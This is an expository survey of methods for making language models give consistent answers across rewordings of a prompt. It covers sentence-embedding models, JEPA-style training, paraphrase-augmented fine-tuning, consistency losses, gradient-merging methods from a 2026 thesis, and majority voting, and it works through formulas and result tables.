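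Squared distance is a poor measure of how much a change affects meaning. Suppose that adding "not" moves a sentence's vector by 0.1, while a harmless rewording moves it by 0.3. An LCM trained on squared distance would be penalized nine times as much for the harmless rewording (0.09) as for reversing the meaning (0.01). These distances are invented, and SONAR may do better. Barrault and colleagues chose it partly for its results on xsim++, which tests whether an encoder can tell a true translation from near copies with a changed name, number or negation. Passing this test shows that the encoder can separate these sentences, but the transformer must also predict the right next vector.

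Barrault and colleagues' summarisation results leave it unclear how often this goes wrong. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, a classifier scored whether the source supported everything in each summary. It gave the LCM 0.36, compared with 0.55 to 0.69 for three token models of similar size. The LCM may invent details, but the human summaries scored 0.35, so the classifier may penalise a style that the LCM shares with them.

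### Predicting one view from another

A generator can avoid these losses by keeping its tokens and using sentence vectors only in training. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, adapt the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a method from computer vision in which a network learns to predict the vector of one view of a thing from the vector of another. Two photographs of the same building are two views of it. For language, Huang and colleagues mostly use an English description and the computer code that carries it out:

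loss = next-token loss + λ × d(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))

Enc is the last layer's hidden state for the final token, and d is a distance based on cosine similarity. The researchers compute Pred without a separate network, by appending up to four special tokens to the text and taking the hidden state of the last one. If they append none, Pred is the text's own vector. A mask prevents the text and the code from influencing each other's vectors. The weight λ sets how much the match matters.

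The distance between the predicted and actual vectors would be smallest if every input had the same vector. The next-token loss works against this, because the model couldn't then predict different continuations. But when Huang and colleagues trained a model with the next-token loss alone, the distance hardly changed.

The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs. Regular expressions are patterns that programmers use to search text. NQ-Open consists of factual questions.

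| Model and task | Next-token loss only | With the JEPA loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, English to regular expressions | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, NQ-Open | 20.1% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, HellaSwag | 69.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, GSM8K | 44.3% | 45.0% |

The gain on regular expressions is large, but answers had to match the reference exactly, so a different pattern that finds the same text counted as wrong. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the preferred form. The gains on ordinary questions are about one point. Part of these small gains may come from tuning, because Huang and colleagues searched 20 combinations of λ and the number of special tokens for their method, with no equivalent search for plain fine-tuning.

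The results depend heavily on the choice of loss. Replacing the cosine distance with the length of the difference between the vectors reduced accuracy on regular expressions to 2%, and a contrastive loss, which also pushes unrelated pairs apart, reduced it to 34%. The added loss roughly doubles the computation needed for training, although applying it to only a quarter of the batches kept most of the benefit. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes the need for data that naturally comes in pairs as the main limitation.

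In one experiment, Huang and colleagues did use paraphrases. They trained a model from scratch on groups of five, having it predict the vector of each paraphrase from the one before, and then fine-tuned it without the JEPA loss to label film and business reviews. They report statistically significant gains in accuracy on both kinds of review. This comes close to testing whether the method reduces brittleness, but higher accuracy doesn't establish whether the model gives the same label to two wordings of a review.

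The data for a proper test already exist. Their regular-expression task includes machine-made descriptions and crowd workers' rewordings of them. Researchers could give a fine-tuned model both descriptions of each pattern and count how often only one leads to the right code. The loss might well help, since pulling the vectors of both descriptions towards the vector of the same code should also pull them towards each other. But the generator still reads the tokens, so its output could still differ.

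Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, acknowledge that strong alignment between views doesn't necessarily lead to accurate, stable predictions. They store earlier training pairs in a memory and retrieve relevant ones at each step as extra examples. They report consistently better results than LLM-JEPA on regular expressions, database queries, GSM8K and NQ-Open, which again test accuracy. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) extends the approach to language models that fill in masked tokens by diffusion instead of writing from left to right.

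The final token of the input may also be the wrong place to look for a sentence's meaning. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 captions, then measured whether captions of similar pictures had similar hidden states. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement with an image model. Averaging the hidden states of the tokens the model wrote gave 0.410, higher than any single token, while averaging those of the prompt gave 0.184. The model had no special training for this, so part of a caption's meaning seems to become easier to read from the hidden states as the model writes about it.

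Agreement with the image model also hardly varied between random seeds, even though the generated texts differed. The score covers all the captions together, so the vectors for individual captions could still have changed. Wang and colleagues varied the seed, not the wording. Repeating the comparison with reworded captions would show whether a generator's own sentence vectors are steadier than its text.

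## Training a model to treat paraphrases alike

The third remedy keeps the ordinary model and its tokens but changes the training. A model trained on many wordings of a request, all with the same answer, may learn that the wording doesn't matter. Researchers can also add a loss that penalises the model when two wordings of the same request lead to different outputs or hidden states. Nobody has to design an encoding of meaning, and developers can apply the method to a model they already have.

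### From damaged text to reworded prompts

Early work dealt mostly with noise, such as spelling errors. Belinkov and Bisk found in 2017 that these errors damaged translations, and they also trained translation systems on text that contained them. The systems became better at handling the kinds of error in their training text, but training on artificial errors did little to improve their handling of real ones. Adversarial training, which comes from image recognition, finds the small change to an input that most increases a model's loss, then trains the model on the changed input. This is awkward for text because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

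Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, avoided this problem by working with the hidden layer of a classifier that judged the sentiment of reviews. They trained it to minimise

loss + λ × ‖slopes of the loss with respect to the hidden layer‖

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Flatter slopes mean that a small shift in the hidden layer has less effect, which is also how slopes enter the limit that Liu and Chu later calculated for prompts. When 30% of the words in a set of customer reviews were masked, the penalty raised accuracy from 77.9% to at most 79.6%. That is a small gain, and masking words is a poor substitute for rewording them.

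Training on many phrasings of the same question is a simpler method. Ordinary training rewards a model for using a question's style to predict the answer. If the same questions appear in both careful and sloppy prose with the same answers, style no longer helps with that prediction.

In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write 400 prompts for training and another 50 for testing. Their method picks a training prompt at random, uses it for K steps, and then picks another. With K = 4, Llama 3 8B averaged 87.5% accuracy on five tests of reasoning and reading, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points across the 50 new prompts. Training on a prompt written by people gave 81.9% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The paper's main results use the best K for each test, but they are hardly better than those for K = 4. About ten training prompts were often enough.

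This is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers tested the model on the same tasks they trained it on, and the test prompts came from the same ten language models as the training prompts. The standard deviation compares whole prompts, so it can't show how often individual answers changed.

### Penalising different outputs

Training on paraphrases does not tell the model which inputs are paraphrases of each other. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, add this information through the loss. They worked on voice assistants, which have to turn a request such as "wake me up at five am this week" into an intent (set an alarm) and its details (the time and the date). Their method, PPCL, uses

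loss = λ₁ × loss on the original + λ₂ × loss on the rewording + λ₃ × JS(p, q)

Here p and q are the model's probabilities for the next token of its answer after each wording. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ · [sum of p · ln(p/m) over the tokens] + ½ · [sum of q · ln(q/m) over the tokens]

Suppose a model answers a question about a hotel with "Yes" or "No". If the probability of "Yes" is 90% after one wording and 60% after another, the divergence is about 0.063, and greedy decoding gives "Yes" both times. If the probabilities are 52.5% and 47.5%, the divergence is about 0.0013, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The penalty is therefore about 50 times larger for a difference the user would never see than for one that reverses the answer.

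When a paraphrase changes the length of the answer, Qiang and colleagues average the probabilities over all the tokens in each answer before comparing them. The average ignores token order, so a model that put all its probability on "nurse, doctor" after one wording and on "doctor, nurse" after the other would incur no penalty.

They report that PPCL recovered 59% of the performance lost to rewording when the task was to identify the intent, and 69% when it was to find the details. It also did better than simply adding reworded examples to the training data, while using a tenth as many.

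### Pulling hidden states together

CoIN, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a penalty to hidden states instead. According to Sadrieh, it works on groups of four prompts:

- question 1 in template A
- question 1 in template B
- question 2 in template A
- question 2 in template C

The two questions must have different answers. Training pulls the first two prompts together and pushes the first away from the last two:

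loss = −ln [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + sum of e^(s⁻/τ) over the last two prompts)]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the first two prompts, and each s⁻ is the similarity between the first prompt and one of the last two. The temperature τ is set to 0.05, which magnifies small differences in similarity.

Aissi and colleagues found that hidden states tend to group by template, so two different questions in the same template may start out closer together than the same question in two templates. If s⁺ is 0.90, and s⁻ is 0.95 for question 2 in template A and 0.50 for question 2 in template C, the loss is about 1.31. If training lowers the 0.95 to 0.50, the loss falls to less than 0.001.

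### A comparison on unfamiliar tasks

The best comparison of these methods is Sadrieh's thesis, submitted in July 2026. It used four models that had not yet been instruction-tuned: Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh trained each model on up to 48 datasets and tested it on 11 others, which covered kinds of task absent from training, such as entailment and working out who a pronoun refers to. People wrote all the templates. This test is harder than PAFT's because the tasks are new as well as the wording.

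On average across these models, the thesis traced 54% of the variability to particular pairings of template and question. The share ranged from 41% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-0.6B. HellaSwag was the main exception among the tests, at 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly all its questions.

Choosing a better template is therefore a limited remedy, and this holds for training too. Qwen3-0.6B scored slightly higher when trained on the templates that had looked worst in an earlier run (54.1) than on those that had looked best (53.2). Training on all the templates gave 54.9.

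### Merging conflicting gradients

Sadrieh then looked at how different templates change the model during training. The gradient contains a number for each parameter. Its sign shows which way to move the parameter, and its size shows how strongly the loss depends on it. When a batch contains several templates, training normally averages their gradients. In Llama3.2-1B, at least two templates' gradients had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, and averaging reduced the length of the gradient by about a fifth. In Llama3.1-8B, the share was about 64% of the trained parameters. Sadrieh doesn't report this measurement for the Qwen models.

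The 57% is well below the rate expected by chance. If five templates each pushed every parameter up or down at random, at least two would push in opposite directions on 94% of the parameters (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵). The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so the updates from different templates had much in common.

The thesis introduces two ways to combine the gradients. PROMPT-TIES works in three steps:

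1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the positive and negative entries separately and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average only the entries with that sign.

Suppose three templates give one parameter gradients of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and that all three remain after the first step. Their ordinary average is 0.2. The positive gradients add up to 0.8 and the negative one has a magnitude of 0.2, so PROMPT-TIES drops the negative one and averages the other two, which gives 0.4. It keeps the sign with the larger total magnitude, even if fewer gradients have that sign. With gradients of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.2, it would keep the single positive one because 0.5 is larger than the negative total of 0.3.

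PROMPT-DARE removes 20% of the entries at random instead of removing the smallest. It divides the rest by 0.8 to make up for the loss, then follows the same second and third steps.

It isn't obvious why this should make a model steadier. In the first example, the parameter moves twice as far as it would with ordinary averaging, in a direction that increases the third template's loss. When all the templates agree on the sign, steps 2 and 3 change nothing, so the method strengthens updates mainly where the templates conflict. Sadrieh argues that removing the conflict helps the model learn what the templates have in common, but the main evidence is that the method worked on two of the models.

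The table shows the average score on the new tasks and the variance of a question's scores across templates. The variance covers only questions the model can answer under at least one template. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer from 0 to 100, and the variances use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
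| First template only | 48.1 / 0.149 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
| Several templates, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| One template per batch | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
| All of a question's templates in one batch | 50.4 / 0.119 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
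| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| PROMPT-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
| PROMPT-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

The merging methods nearly halved the variance on the two small models. Sadrieh describes the loss of accuracy as small, which is fair for Qwen3-0.6B, where PROMPT-TIES scored 0.7 points lower than shuffling. Sadrieh also writes that the merging methods were the most accurate on this model, but the results table in the thesis contradicts that. The loss was larger on Llama3.2-1B, where PROMPT-TIES scored 2.2 points lower than shuffling and 4.0 points lower than using one template per batch. PROMPT-DARE scored no better on that model than training on the first template alone.

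The size of the reduction also depends on which questions are counted. The variance covers questions for which at least one answer reached an overlap score of 0.375 out of 1, so a partly right answer was enough. On these questions, PROMPT-TIES reduced the variance by 44% on Llama3.2-1B and 50% on Qwen3-0.6B compared with ordinary averaging of the same batches. If only questions with an exactly right answer are counted, the reductions are 25% and 35%.

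When the models ranked the given options by probability instead of writing an answer, the reductions were only 11% and 2%. Sadrieh considers ranking less realistic because users receive written answers, which is a good reason to prefer the results from written answers. But it is still unclear whether merging made the models more consistent in what they chose or mainly in how they wrote it down.

The thesis also gives examples from COPA, a test of cause and effect, using the six questions on which the shuffled version of Llama3.2-1B varied most across seven templates. The shuffled version gave 20 right answers out of 42, and the PROMPT-TIES version gave 29. The PROMPT-TIES version answered four of the six questions the same way under every template, but one of those answers was wrong. It always chose "They took some time apart" as the result of a couple getting engaged. These examples probably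 exaggerate the improvement, because almost any other model would vary less on questions chosen for how much the shuffled version varied.

Merging had no clear advantage on the two larger models. To save computation, Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Sadrieh suggests that merging failed because LoRA updates don't share a common set of coordinates. That problem is known from combining models trained separately. Here all the gradients belong to the same added matrices, so the explanation may not apply. Both large models used LoRA and neither small one did, so the failure could also be due to size.

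Qwen3-8B also gave odd results when trained on only the second template of each dataset, with the lowest variance of any method (0.029) but a score of just 52.3. Sadrieh suspects that this is because the training left the model's output layer unchanged, and warns against relying on these results. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) later reported a similar comparison without the merging methods. There, Qwen3-8B scored 63.4 when trained on one template, well above the 50.1 to 58.5 in the thesis, so the results for this model seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

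The two works also differ on how best to arrange the templates. The thesis recommends shuffling them, while Sadrieh and Štefánik found that using one template per batch raised the worst template's score more reliably. Both advise against putting all of a question's templates in the same batch with ordinary averaging.

No method came close to removing brittleness. In the later comparison, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of the average score.

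### Why the added losses failed to transfer

CoIN and PPCL usually did no better than training on several templates with the ordinary loss. The main exception was PPCL on Llama3.1-8B, which had the lowest variance and the highest score with the worst template. Sadrieh tested whether each added loss changed what it was meant to change.

CoIN made hidden states more similar for two wordings of the same question than for different questions, but mainly at the last token of the correct answer, where it compares them during training. The gap in similarity there was 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. CoIN had little or no advantage at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to start answering. A likely reason is that the two wordings share an answer, while the question they are compared with has a different one. The model can therefore satisfy the loss by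 recording the answer it has just read, without representing the two wordings alike.

Sadrieh then moved the comparison to the last token of the prompt and retrained the two small models. The difference in similarity at that token rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 on both. But the score fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B, and the variance stayed the same or got slightly worse. This supports the view that the distance between hidden states is a poor explanation of brittleness, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation because the training changed the hidden states directly.

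On the training tasks, PPCL gave the Llama models more similar output probabilities across templates than any other method did, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik add that training on several templates had already reduced the divergence two- to fivefold on familiar tasks, so PPCL's penalty had little left to improve.

Training on several templates also works much better on tasks the model has trained on than on new ones. For new questions from the training tasks, shuffled templates reduced the variance by 62% on Llama3.2-1B and 53% on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with the average for training on one template. On new tasks, the reductions were only 11% and 9%. This may explain why PAFT and PPCL looked so successful in their original experiments, which tested the tasks the models had trained on. This kind of training should probably help a company that uses a model for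 one task much more than someone who wants a general assistant to handle any wording.

The comparison has limits. Sadrieh tuned the weight of PPCL's penalty on only one model and used CoIN's published settings unchanged, so better tuning might improve both methods. Most of the tests required short answers, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

### When the wording ought to matter

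Training a model to ignore wording could also teach it to ignore a "not". The ordinary loss guards against this only if the training data contain enough questions whose answers depend on that word. The added penalty in PPCL doesn't help, because it compares only inputs that are supposed to get the same answer. If a paraphrasing program turns "Which of these drugs is not safe for children?" into "Which of these drugs is safe for children?" and keeps the old answer, the model learns to give the same answer to two questions with opposite meanings.

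Qiang and colleagues filtered their paraphrases to avoid such mistakes, but they also deliberately trained on some changes of meaning. Their data included phrases that sound like the original but mean something else, much as "I scream" sounds like "ice cream". A voice assistant should put ice cream on the shopping list even if the speech recogniser transcribed it as "I scream". If the user had typed "I scream", the assistant would have less reason to assume a mistake.

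CoIN's pairs of different questions help prevent a model from treating everything alike, but they are probably too easy to teach it about "not". A question about a hotel's pool and one about a drug's safety differ in nearly every word. If their similarity is already 0.50, as in the earlier example, pushing them further apart hardly changes the loss. A negated version of the original question might have a similarity of 0.95 to it. Adding that version to the group would bring the loss back to about 1.31, so training would push the two strongly apart. Questions with exchanged roles or changed numbers could serve the same purpose.

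Neither the main experiments on PAFT nor Sadrieh's thesis tested whether a model changes its answer when one crucial word in the question changes. Both varied the template and left the question alone, so any "not" in the question stayed in place. The thesis also tested entailment, where ignoring negation should lower the score. These tests make severe damage unlikely but could easily miss a small loss of sensitivity to meaning. On Llama3.2-1B, where merging lowered both the variance and the score, the model might have become less responsive to its input. A direct test would be to give the negated questions written by Yoon and colleagues to the models from before and after training, and count how often each fails to change its answer.

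### Averaging over several wordings

Some remedies change how people use the model without changing the model. Sadrieh describes methods that correct a model's bias towards certain answers, methods that search for a better prompt, and methods that ask the model the same question in several phrasings and combine the answers. The simplest way to combine them is to take the most common answer.

If each wording of a question has an independent 70% chance of getting the right answer, a majority vote over five wordings is right 84% of the time. When two users each ask the question once, one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one 42% of the time. If each user instead gets the result of a vote over a separate set of five wordings, this falls to 27%. But voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If each wording has only a 40% chance of success, the vote is right 32%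 of the time. In practice, different wordings also tend to lead to the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of voting.

Voting over five wordings takes about five times as much computation for every question, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. Training is done only once. In Sadrieh's experiments, a run with several templates took six to ten hours, on one processor for the small models and on four for the larger ones. But voting works with a commercial model that users can't retrain. It suits short answers best, because there is no obvious way to take a majority vote over five different drafts of a letter.

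*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses voting during training instead. The model answers several variations of a prompt, and the most common answer becomes the label for all of them. A second loss pulls the less confident and minority responses towards the majority. People don't need to supply correct answers, and the researchers report that accuracy and agreement both improved on prompt formats the model hadn't seen in training. But if most wordings lead to the same wrong answer, the model will learn to give that answer to the others too.
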